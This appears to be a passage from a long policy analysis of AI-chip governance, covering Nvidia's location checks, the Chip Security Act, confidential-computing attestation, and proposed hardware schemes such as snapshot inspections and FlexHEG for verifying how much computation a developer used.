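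Nvidia has not given a start date. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that the company has also not disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedure. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell more chips to a provider that didn't comply. That would matter to a growing cloud company, but much less to one that already had the chips it wanted and planned to send them to China.

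Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Delay measurements can repeatedly place a chip within a few hundred kilometres, and a visitor can establish which building it is in. If a chip's fastest reply time rose suddenly after a visit, that would be a good reason to go back.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

In early May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, was planning a law to verify the location of AI chips after they are sold, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act later that month, with Foster among the cosponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

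The committee's version is looser than the original. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* summarises the bill as requiring advanced chips to have security mechanisms that verify their location before export. The 2025 text, reproduced in ETO's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), defined such a mechanism broadly, as anything based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security, but listed no options. A July 2025 draft amendment, published by the House Rules Committee, added examples, starting with periodic on-site audits. The March 2026 version also lists audits.

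Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the mechanisms permitted by the Act as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. An attestation here seems to mean a company's own statement about its chips, not a message signed by a chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) says the Commerce Department would choose among these options and that one would be enough. The department could therefore comply with the Act without making any chip report its location.

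Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, quotes the March text and compares its deadlines with those of May 2025.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce makes rules for reporting chips that fail a check, including signs of tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
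| Commerce completes a study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if it finds them appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the study |

If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and the stronger ones might not be required until December 2030, if ever. These are the latest dates the Act allows, so the department could move faster.

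Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic". A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips into place for the day, so at least some visits should be unannounced. Combining audits with daily location checks would also help, because a company would find it much harder to use the same chips to pass inspections at several distant sites.

The rule on failed checks may be the most useful part of the Act. If a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of prohibited countries, the company would have to tell BIS after allowing a reasonable time for repairs. The company would then have to explain why a server had stopped reporting. Without this duty, a smuggler could unenrol a server and might go unnoticed.

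The Act was not yet law when Eastland reported on its progress on 4 December 2026. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the day before to include it in the annual defence bill, and he was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it. The final text was not public, but people familiar with the negotiations said the three chip bills in the package, including this one, had changed very little.

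### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But that November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement the measures. He summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, which relayed the interview, the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm it.

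Foster wants the bill to pass and his account is unsupported, so it deserves some caution, but Nvidia's public actions are consistent with it. In December 2025, three months before the association's objection, the company confirmed that it had built location software and had been demonstrating it privately. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, it made the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. It would be odd for Nvidia to impose the tool on customers around the world if the basic idea didn't work.

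A location check for a cooperative customer needs only ordinary software and a network connection, but the association could still be right about the harder task of designing one that holds up against an owner who controls the building, the network and the server. Nvidia has published no test of Fleet Intelligence against such an owner. The association also represents other chipmakers, whose chips may have different security features.

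The disagreement could affect what the law requires in practice. The March text requires the Commerce Department to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date the Act becomes law. If location signals seemed infeasible on that date, the department could settle for audits. Nvidia's announcement, made weeks before the Act might pass, makes it much harder to argue that such signals are infeasible, at least for its newer chips.

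### Kill switches and backdoors

In 2025 some American commentators and politicians suggested that exported chips should contain a kill switch, which would let someone disable them remotely. Nvidia replied in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way to get around a system's security. Nvidia argued that hackers could find such features and use them to take control of the chips.

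A stolen master key could shut down chips in hospitals and banks as well as those held by smugglers, which is a strong argument against kill switches. The argument is much weaker against location checks, which require a chip to sign a random number but don't let anyone control the chip. Deccan Chronicle reports that software experts thought Nvidia could build location checks without making its products less secure. Any extra software on a server carries some risk, but outside researchers can examine the published code of Nvidia's agent.

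The Chinese government was also worried. In 2025 its top cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with American export limits, and asked whether Nvidia's products contained backdoors. Calls in Washington for location checks had helped prompt the questioning. Nvidia said there were none, but it is hard to prove that a chip with billions of components has no hidden function. Proposals for such checks can therefore cost Nvidia sales even before Congress passes anything.

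When Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence that December, it stressed that the service could not switch off or control a chip. If the software found a chip in Shanghai, Nvidia could tell the authorities, but the chip would keep working.

Foster wants to go further. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip could connect only after a licence check. Under a similar proposal from Aguirre, large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. In both cases, whoever grants permission could also withhold it, which comes very close to a kill switch. Nvidia's objection therefore applies much more directly to these plans than to the Chip Security Act.

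### A register of chips

Location checks are most useful for maintaining a register of each chip's identity, owner, approved site and date of last successful check. The March version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that the department should have to keep this record, partly because it could later help to verify an international treaty. The record would be more useful than the current monthly sales reports, which apparently don't have to include serial numbers.

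Even a complete register of exports would omit most of the world's AI computing capacity, because roughly three-quarters of it is in the United States. An American developer could train a model that exceeds every legal compute threshold on chips the Act does not cover. A register for counting computation would also have to include domestic chips, and neither Nvidia's requirement nor the Act would create such a register.

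If a register does list every chip at a site, a regulator can calculate the most computation that could have happened there. At full 16-bit speed, 1,000 H100s can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. Even at 8 bits, they would stay well below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The regulator could reasonably conclude that nobody had trained a model from scratch above that threshold at the site during those 30 days.

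For larger sites, the ceiling doesn't establish how the chips were used. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would just pass 10^25 FLOP in the same 30 days. But they could also have spent the month answering chatbot users' questions or sat idle, and their location would be the same in each case.

Fleet Intelligence's other readings could narrow this down, since an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. But these readings pass through the customer's server, and Nvidia describes the chip's signature only as part of the identity check. An operator trying to hide a training run could try to alter them on the way. Even unaltered readings would need careful interpretation, because the standard utilisation figure in Nvidia's monitoring tools is the share of time in which a chip was doing any work. A chip could show 100% while doing only a small fraction of the arithmetic it could do.

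None of the listed readings identifies the model or the person using it. A developer in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia, and every location check will pass because the chips haven't moved. If two developers rented the same 10,000 chips in alternate weeks, the location record couldn't show how much computation went to each developer's model.

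## What attestation on Nvidia's chips proves

An inspector who wanted to divide a data centre's computation among the models it trained would need a record of what the chips did. Nvidia's AI chips, starting with the H100, have a feature called confidential computing, which lets them sign statements about themselves. Nvidia sells it to companies that want to use private data or models on rented machines without letting the cloud company read them. A signed statement is strong evidence of a chip's identity and settings, but it doesn't record how much computation the chip has done.

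### From the factory key to the signed report

Every AI server also has an ordinary processor, called the host processor, that runs the operating system and hands work to the AI chips. Confidential computing requires both kinds of chip. It first sets up a trusted execution environment on the host processor, which in most servers is made by Intel or AMD. This environment is a sealed-off area whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The protection then extends to the AI chip.

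Nvidia outlines how attestation works in a white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), but hasn't published a full specification. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how it works on the H100 from driver code, intercepted messages and patents. The sequence is roughly as follows.

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private key into the chip's fuses. Every chip has a different key, and only a small security processor inside the chip can use it. Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key.
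2. When the chip starts, it runs only firmware that carries Nvidia's signature. It also records hashes of the firmware and of important settings, a procedure known as measured boot.
3. The chip mixes its built-in secret with some of those hashes to make a second key, which will sign its reports. Different firmware would produce a different key. The first key signs a certificate for the second.
4. The host processor starts the trusted execution environment and signs its own report on the software loaded there. Nvidia's driver, running inside the environment, agrees on encryption keys with the AI chip so that they can exchange data privately.
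5. The verifier, which can be a program in the environment or an outside service, checks a chain of five certificates from the chip's reporting key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate and asks Nvidia whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.
6. The chip sends a signed report containing 64 records, each with a hash. The verifier compares them with Nvidia's list of approved values. If they match, the customer can start giving the chip work.

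(The H100 can do all of this in protected mode, even though it can't take part in Fleet Intelligence's identity check.)

### What a passing check establishes

As with Fleet Intelligence's identity check, a pass shows that the chip is genuine and started with approved firmware, but here it also shows that protected mode was on. The host processor's report adds hashes of the software that started in the environment. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that keeps a server's disk encrypted until these hashes match the expected values. Other computers then keep checking that the server is still in protected mode.

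The AI chip's own records cover its firmware and settings but not the computation it runs. An H100 would produce the same hashes whether it then spent 29 days performing 10^21 operations or sat idle. The records also don't identify the AI model or show what any other chip in the building was doing.

Protected mode makes a customer's job harder to observe. It is meant to keep the work secret from whoever operates the machine, so Nvidia disables the chip's performance counters, which could reveal what the customer is doing. A mode for software developers turns the counters back on, but the chip's report shows that it is in that mode. A cloud company's remote management tools show little more than whether the chip is healthy. The company still has its billing records, but a regulator who required protected mode everywhere would lose some of the other evidence the company could have supplied.

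A regulator could get further by approving the training software. If the host processor's hashes matched a program the regulator had examined, and that program multiplied parameters by tokens by six and signed the running total, existing hardware could provide a signed estimate of the computation. But the regulator would have to read every developer's code, read it again after each change, and make sure that no training could bypass the count. Ansari cites Heim and colleagues' judgment that detailed checks of this kind aren't currently possible without looking at the customer's code or data. The total would also cover only the jobs the owner chose to run with the approved program.

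### What a signed total would need

A developer training a model on 10,000 H100s, in 1,250 servers of eight, would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation. Each server would contribute about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. The developer couldn't prove the run's total with signatures from today's chips.

The chips' counters are not trustworthy, and protected mode turns them off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the same limit on the newer B200, where Nvidia's profiling software ran but could no longer measure what the chip was doing.

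The reports don't show whether the chips worked on the same job. Each server's share of the computation is less than a tenth of the European Commission's 10^23 guideline for a general-purpose model, so 1,250 accurate reports could describe one model at the European threshold or 1,250 small ones. To settle this, the chips would have to sign a record of which other chips they exchanged data with, because a label written by the owner wouldn't be enough.

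The record also has to survive restarts. A chip destroys its encryption keys for the session when it resets, and a counter in ordinary memory would go back to zero. Resets would be frequent in a large run, as Meta's stoppages with Llama 3.1 suggest. A chip could keep its count in permanent memory that only allows the number to rise. It could also send the verifier frequent signed readings, although a crash would then lose the record of any work done since the last reading.

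Proving that no job is missing is probably the hardest part. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up, although Nvidia's release notes recommend repeating it regularly. A chip that passed on Monday and again on Tuesday could have restarted in ordinary mode in between and worked on something else. Continuous checks would help with known chips, because a reset breaks the encrypted session and the verifier could ask why, but they would not reveal chips unknown to the verifier.

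### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with protection on and off on a single server with eight B200s.

| Job | Approximate slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering users on one chip, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Answering users on four chips | 1.5% |
| Answering users on eight chips | 3% |
| Answering users on one chip, with unadapted software | 35–39% |
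| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
| Training on eight chips, in one test at 8-bit precision | 24% |

The arithmetic runs at almost full speed. The delay comes from encrypting what the chips send to the host processor and to each other, and training involves a lot of traffic between chips. In Nvidia's own tests, inference ran at up to 98% of normal speed, which fits the better results in the table. Both companies have a commercial interest in reporting small slowdowns, but Asad and Grunseid also published their poor results and explained how to reproduce the comparison.

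If a 10–13% slowdown held for the whole cluster in the example, the 29-day run would take 32 or 33 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the extra time would add roughly $1.4–1.8 million to a $14 million bill. A developer could afford that but would be unlikely to accept it voluntarily.

The slowdown across thousands of chips could be much worse. AI chips in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network cards. Protected mode blocks this on the B200, so the data has to pass through the host processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second on the encrypted connection between a chip and its host, while Meta's Llama cluster had network links of 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) a second. This route could make exchanges between servers several times slower, but Asad and Grunseid didn't test this. A newer standard would let the network card join the protected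 system, once the processor, AI chip and network card all support it.

### From eight chips to thousands

Nertney and Mandakolathur list confidential computing as supported on groups of up to eight chips for both the H100's generation and Blackwell, although the older chips leave the traffic among the eight unencrypted. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on AI chips didn't yet support jobs on several chips at once, but that was already out of date.

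The latest generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a rack of 72 AI chips, which Nvidia calls the first trusted execution environment at that scale. Vera Rubin has entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. In June, Nvidia was still working out how to treat so many parts as one system. The abstract for its CC Summit (2026) talk that month mentions a solution for several machines and describes attesting dozens of AI chips, processors and switches together as a challenge.

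Even Nvidia's standard "pod" of 1,152 Rubin chips contains 16 such racks, and 10,000 chips would fill 139. A verifier could check each rack separately and, with 139 passing results, know a good deal about the equipment. It would still need another way to show that the racks had worked on the same model.

### What is ready and what needs research

Ansari rates governance mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

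| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection of chips and data centres | Deployable now |
| Attestation built on today's commercial products | Near-term |
| Attestation that withstands a state with physical access to the chip | Requires R&D |
| Proof of facts about a training job, such as its total computation | Requires R&D |
| Operation counters built into the chip for regulators | Requires R&D |

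"Near-term" is a fair label for attestation, even though Nvidia already sells it, because a regulator would still have to set up its own verifier, decide which hashes to accept and connect the results to a register of chips. Nobody has done that yet.

The last row will take longest. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features, and about 4 more years to get enough of the new chips into use. If the work began at the end of 2026, regulators could rely on the counters sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, a signed total will have to depend on software or on the developer's word, though several groups have proposed new designs to provide the missing features.

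### Trusting the holder of the root key

Every certificate chain ends at a root certificate that Nvidia signs for itself. Whoever holds the matching private key can certify any device as a genuine Nvidia chip, including an ordinary computer that imitates one. Nvidia also signs the firmware, so it could in principle approve a version that reports false hashes. It also runs the service for checking which certificates are still valid.

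Outsiders can check some of this. Nvidia has published the code of a verifier that customers can run themselves instead of relying on its online service, though they still need Nvidia's approved values. Most of the firmware remains secret. Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's control registers from outside and found that protected mode hid nearly all of them. But 1,042 locations still returned data, and Nvidia's public documents don't explain what those locations are for. The researchers also found that some control information travels unencrypted between the host processor and the AI chip, and reported their findings to Nvidia.

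Relying on attestation also requires trusting Intel and AMD, because a flaw in the host processor's environment can undermine the protection on the AI chip. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on security flaws in the two companies' versions of that environment, flaws that need updates to fix.

An American regulator checking an American developer may find it acceptable to rely on these companies, since they answer to American courts. Verifying a treaty with China this way would be much harder, because Chinese inspectors would have to trust reports certified by a company that the American government could order to cooperate. American inspectors would have the same worry about Huawei.

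### Why the owner is the harder adversary

Confidential computing was built for customers who don't fully trust a cloud company. The customer writes the software inside the protected environment and wants the protection to work. When a regulator checks a developer's computation total, the regulator can't simply trust the developer. But the developer writes the software inside the environment and, if it owns the data centre, also controls everything outside it.

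A chip's owner has more opportunity to defeat attestation than an outside thief, who may get one short visit and has to avoid being caught. The owner can take months, practise on spare chips, control the power and the network, and decide which machines inspectors see. Researchers have published physical attacks that undermined this kind of attestation. Chipmakers respond that the technology isn't meant to stop such attacks, and Nvidia's white paper lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. That limit is reasonable for a product that protects customers in a guarded data centre, but it excludes physical attacks by the owner, which should worry a regulator most.

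The white paper also excludes attacks that only stop the system from working, such as cutting the power. An outage is a nuisance for a cloud customer, but it leaves a regulator who is adding up computation without a report and unable to tell whether the chip was off or busy with something else.

Ansari is somewhat less worried about physical attacks, because they are hard to repeat across thousands of chips. Each chip has its own key, so an owner who wanted to falsify the reports of 5,000 chips would have to tamper with all of them or find a flaw they share. Separate keys help only if the verifier keeps track of individual chips, because one stolen key could repeatedly fool a verifier that checked only whether a report came from some genuine Nvidia chip. Ansari worries more about a state planting a flaw during design or manufacture, since the flaw would be in every chip in a production run.

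He therefore suggests judging the hardware, much as nuclear inspectors do, by whether tampering leaves traces an inspector can find, not whether it is impossible. This seems a sensible standard, at least for chips the owner has declared.

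## Chips designed to prove how much computation was done

Today's chips can't produce a trustworthy count of their own computation, so several researchers have designed systems that could. All of these systems need a record made on each chip and a complete list of chips. Without the list, even a perfect record proves little, because the owner could move a job to unlisted chips.

### Snapshots of a model in training

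*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, proposes an early and influential scheme. Shavit assumes that a developer will break a training rule only if it expects to look innocent afterwards. The scheme has four steps.

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip briefly pauses the work and copies the model parameters, or "weights", in the chip's memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy contains only a slice of it. The developer stores the copy, and the chip keeps its hash.
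2. The developer keeps a training record, which includes the data in the order the model received it, the settings, and copies of the whole model at regular intervals. It gives inspectors only hashes of this record.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce a training record that leads to that slice of the model. Inspectors rerun a few stretches of the training and see whether they get nearly the same parameters.

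A slice contains millions of numbers that depend on everything that happened earlier in the run, so it should be very hard to invent a different history that ends in the same slice. The snapshots have to come at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each one. To protect the developer's secrets, the rerun would take place on a sealed-off cluster that both sides trust.

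The fourth step is the least certain. Shavit says the available tests for false training records are rules of thumb, and researchers had already found ways to fool some of them. For example, a developer could report a run of 10^26 FLOP as ten separate runs of 10^25, each starting from the model the previous one produced. He would therefore require every run to start from random numbers generated by a known procedure, so that inspectors could tell a new model from a partly trained one.

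Firmware also has no simple way to distinguish training an AI model from other work, such as simulating the climate. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt, and the scheme would prove nothing about them.

### How many chips to inspect

Most physical attacks on a chip leave damage that an inspector could find. Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because one incriminating snapshot or one chip with signs of tampering is enough.

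Suppose a share q of the chips took part in a hidden run. One randomly chosen chip misses the run with probability 1 − q, and n chips all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln (1 − q)

If 1% of the chips took part, that is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005, or 299 inspections after rounding up.

The answer depends on the share of chips that took part. The total number of chips matters only because a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock. The table assumes a hidden run on 10,000 H100s, which would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation.

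| Chips in the register | Share used by the hidden run | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 1 million | 1% | 299 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The developer wouldn't gain much by using fewer chips for longer. About 800 chips could do the same job in a year, but inspectors who drew a new sample every month would have 12 chances to find one of them.

The number of inspections needed would be somewhat higher, because some chips might not have saved a snapshot. Shavit assumes each chip saves one every ten days on average, so about 5% of the chips in a month-long run would have none, which raises 299 inspections to 314. A snapshot taken before a run passes the legal limit also doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore claims only that his scheme would catch runs of at least twice the limit. To be sure of catching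 runs of 10^25 FLOP, a regulator would have to set the limit at half that.

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to monitor chips worldwide. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. This would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the sample comes from the register, so inspections would miss any chip that was never registered.

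### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

Shavit's scheme relies on the AI chip's own firmware to record what the chip does. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, give this job to a separate processor. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, came up with the idea and published an interim report with three colleagues in August 2024. The British research funding agency ARIA commissioned a fuller report, which followed in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering.

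The separate "guarantee processor" monitors the data entering and leaving the AI chip, checks it against agreed rules and signs the results. Ideally, data could reach the AI chip only through this processor. One way to ensure this would be to build the processor into the network card, which data centres can already buy from different manufacturers.

The guarantee processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so its designers could publish the whole design without giving away an AI chipmaker's secrets. Outsiders could then compare the design with scans of randomly chosen processors. As a further precaution, each device could contain three of these processors from different manufacturers and act on the result that at least two of them produce.

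A secure enclosure around both chips protects them from the owner. If inspectors only want truthful records, the enclosure only has to show signs of tampering, and seals and security cameras might be enough. But if the chips have to obey rules in future, the enclosure must disable the AI chip before the owner can disconnect the guarantee processor. It could do this by sending a destructive electrical surge through the chip or by permanently altering tiny fuses inside it.

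Such an enclosure would be hard to build. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let this heat out without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. It should also stay shut for years, but AI chips sometimes fail and technicians need to replace them. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available in 2025, though they can't say how much this would cost per device.

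### Adding up the work of thousands of chips

Each guarantee processor would produce a signed record, or "receipt", of the work its chip did. To get the total for a model, the processors would have to combine their records without counting any work twice. Petrie and Aarne propose the following method.

1. The operator switches each AI chip off and on again to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor starts a new count at zero.
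2. As the AI chip works, the guarantee processor adds up the operations.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a list of every chip whose work could have affected the data, with a separate count for each.
4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
5. When the finished model leaves the system, a processor signs the final list. The sum of the counts is the model's total.

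Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips kept only a running total, A would receive 3,000, add its own 2,000 again and report 5,000. If they instead kept a list with a separate count for each chip, it would show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, giving the correct total of 3,000. A list for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, very little next to the gigabytes that AI chips exchange. The developer wouldn't have to reveal the list, because the processors could sign a simpler statement that the total was below 10^25.

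This is close to a hardware version of Aguirre's causal graph, since the list includes any work that might have influenced the result. The list would therefore include recalculated intermediate results, which the European Commission lets developers leave out, so a signed total could be higher than the legal total. The signed total could also miss work that the Commission counts. If a chip generates only synthetic text that the software rejects, and sends nothing to any other chip, its operations are never added to the model's total.

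The method assumes that each guarantee processor can get an accurate count from its own AI chip. The count could come from the chip's counters, the instructions it receives or its power use, but an owner might be able to falsify any of these. To check the count, the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the answers. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor about 1/192 as powerful as a Blackwell chip, enough to check one of the chip's 192 main computing units.

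Data from outside the system is another weak point. A developer could train a model up to the limit, save it, restart the chips and load the half-trained model as if it were ordinary training data, with the count back at zero. To prevent this, auditors could inspect samples of outside data and sign the data's hash if satisfied that people had produced it. The processors could also refuse large amounts of unexplained data until several months after someone had registered its hash. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a delay of three months, Petrie and Aarne calculate that a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by restarting.

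### Proving that nothing else ran

A signed total for one model doesn't show that the developer trained no others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that to rule out undeclared models, inspectors must confirm that the declared jobs took place as described and followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large jobs, and that there are no hidden data centres. This working paper for the research institute RAND drew partly on 18 interviews with experts and had not yet been peer-reviewed.

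For the declared jobs, Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates. A chip would sign a statement that a certain model came from certain code and data, or that a certain piece of text came from a certain model and prompt. A limited version already exists as open-source software. Making sure that a chip certifies every job is harder, but necessary, because otherwise the owner could leave out the incriminating ones. They would have each chip run only approved system software, which would create a certificate for every job and prevent the owner from deleting it.

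Inspectors could then do whole-site accounting by comparing the certificates with everything the data centre could have done. Take a site with 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. There are about 2.6 million seconds in 30 days, so the site's monthly capacity is:

10,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds = 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The chips are also available for 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the certificates explain 95% of that time. The other 360,000 chip-hours are equivalent to 500 chips working all month. At 40% utilisation, they could perform:

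0.05 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^25 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 19 months, and one of 10^26 would take 16 years.

That would be a good result for a single site, but a developer with 20 such sites could combine the unexplained time at all of them and finish the 10^25 run in about a month. Inspectors would have to add up the unexplained time for each developer as well as for each site. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about combining small violations of different kinds, such as a little unexplained time at known sites and a few hidden chips. They suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

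The example compares chip-time because comparing operations alone would leave a much larger gap. At 40% utilisation, an honest site would declare only about 10^25 of its 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so inspectors couldn't treat the rest as suspicious. A developer could use half the chips for a declared job of 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the other half for a secret run of the same size, then claim that the declared job used all 10,000 chips at 20% utilisation, which is low but within the normal range. The number of operations would be correct for the declared job, yet the secret run would reach 10^25 FLOP in two months. Signed start and end times from each chip would reveal the false claim, because they would show that half the chips never worked on the declared job.

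Chip-time alone isn't enough either. The developer could run both jobs on all 10,000 chips, switching rapidly between them, and declare only one. The declared job would then seem to account for every chip-hour, but a reliable counter would show twice as many operations as that job needed.

If the developer could also falsify the counter, inspectors would have to judge whether the declared job should really have taken a month. For that they would need to know how fast a given job can run on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. (They would also compare the chips' power use with what the job should need, using sensors outside the chips.)

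Even accurate totals wouldn't show whether a developer had described its jobs truthfully. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who says that 80% of a data centre is serving users and 20% is training, when the whole site is training one model. The chip-hours and operations could both still match the developer's report. Inspectors would need the certificates to show which code each chip ran and which other chips it exchanged data with.

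Aguirre's totals count a teacher model's computation again for every student model. The FlexHEG lists would also solve this problem. They identify the chip and session behind each count, so an inspector could count each piece of work once.

### Replacing the chips already in use

In whole-site accounting, a chip that can't produce certificates has to count as unexplained for the whole month. If 1,000 of the 10,000 chips in the example were too old to produce them, and certificates explained 95% of the other chips' time, the unexplained share would rise from 5% to 14.5%. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would then take less than seven months.

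Petrie and Aarne's timetable for new chips is similar to the one Ansari cites, but its lower end is more optimistic. They estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs, and that the older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the largest training runs. If the work began at the end of 2026, the new chips could replace the older ones in those runs as early as late 2030. The second range assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing quickly. If growth slowed, the older chips would remain important for longer.

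Governments could speed this up by paying to replace old chips, but Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Governments might have to pay more than once, because some security flaws cannot be repaired after a chip leaves the factory.

Adding a guarantee processor to existing servers, by changing the network card or plugging in an extra board, would be much cheaper. Petrie and Aarne thought in April 2025 that this could happen within two to four years if the new parts worked well with existing equipment. An owner could disconnect an added processor more easily than one built into the chip, so the added processor would depend more on the enclosure.

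At the time, a FlexHEG prototype could measure a chip's power use in detail, which is far short of producing a signed total of a large model's computation. Petrie and Aarne proposed a $10–100 million programme to develop a complete system. Their estimates for its four projects total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, and possibly more, before anyone combines the results into a finished device.

They also estimated that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with neighbouring chips over its fast links would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting everything it exchanges with its memory about 11%. They guessed that developers would normally accept an extra cost of 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required it, but these figures describe what might be tolerable, not what a real device would cost.

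Petrie and Aarne wanted the system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build by 2030. Meeting the 2027 target now looks very unlikely. In April 2026, Ansari still listed operation counters built for regulators among the mechanisms with no working prototype.

### Who controls the rules

AI changes quickly, so a guarantee processor has to accept new rules after it leaves the factory. If the processor only produces evidence, the owner can decide whether to install an update, because each certificate records which version of the rules the processor used. But FlexHEG could also enforce rules, for example by stopping any training run that passed 10^26 FLOP. The owner would then have a reason to refuse an update.

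Petrie and Aarne would deal with this by requiring each chip to have a licence that expires after, say, three months. The chip would stop working without a valid licence, and each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules the chip could use. An owner could block a command to stop the chip, but couldn't forge a licence to keep it running.

As with Foster's proposed licences, the issuer could shut down a chip by refusing to renew its licence. If most AI chips worked this way, a government with the only key could cripple another country's AI industry or block research it disliked. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a global system would have "significant potential for abuse".

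Their main answer is to divide control among several parties. Suppose five governments each hold a key, and a chip accepts new rules only if at least four of them sign. No government could then change the rules alone, and any two could block a change. In general, if k of n parties must sign, any n − k + 1 of them can block a change.

This works well for new rules but can be dangerous for licences. If every licence also needed four signatures, any two governments could shut down all the chips by refusing to sign. Letting any one of the five issue a licence would reduce that risk, but a single government could then keep an ally's chips running after the ally broke the agreement. Requiring different numbers of signatures for rules and licences would help, but no number removes both risks.

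A chip without a licence could also fall back on a basic set of rules that always allowed small jobs and certain approved models. These rights would be worth little if the authorities could withdraw them, but making them irrevocable would also make it very hard to fix a security flaw in the basic rules.

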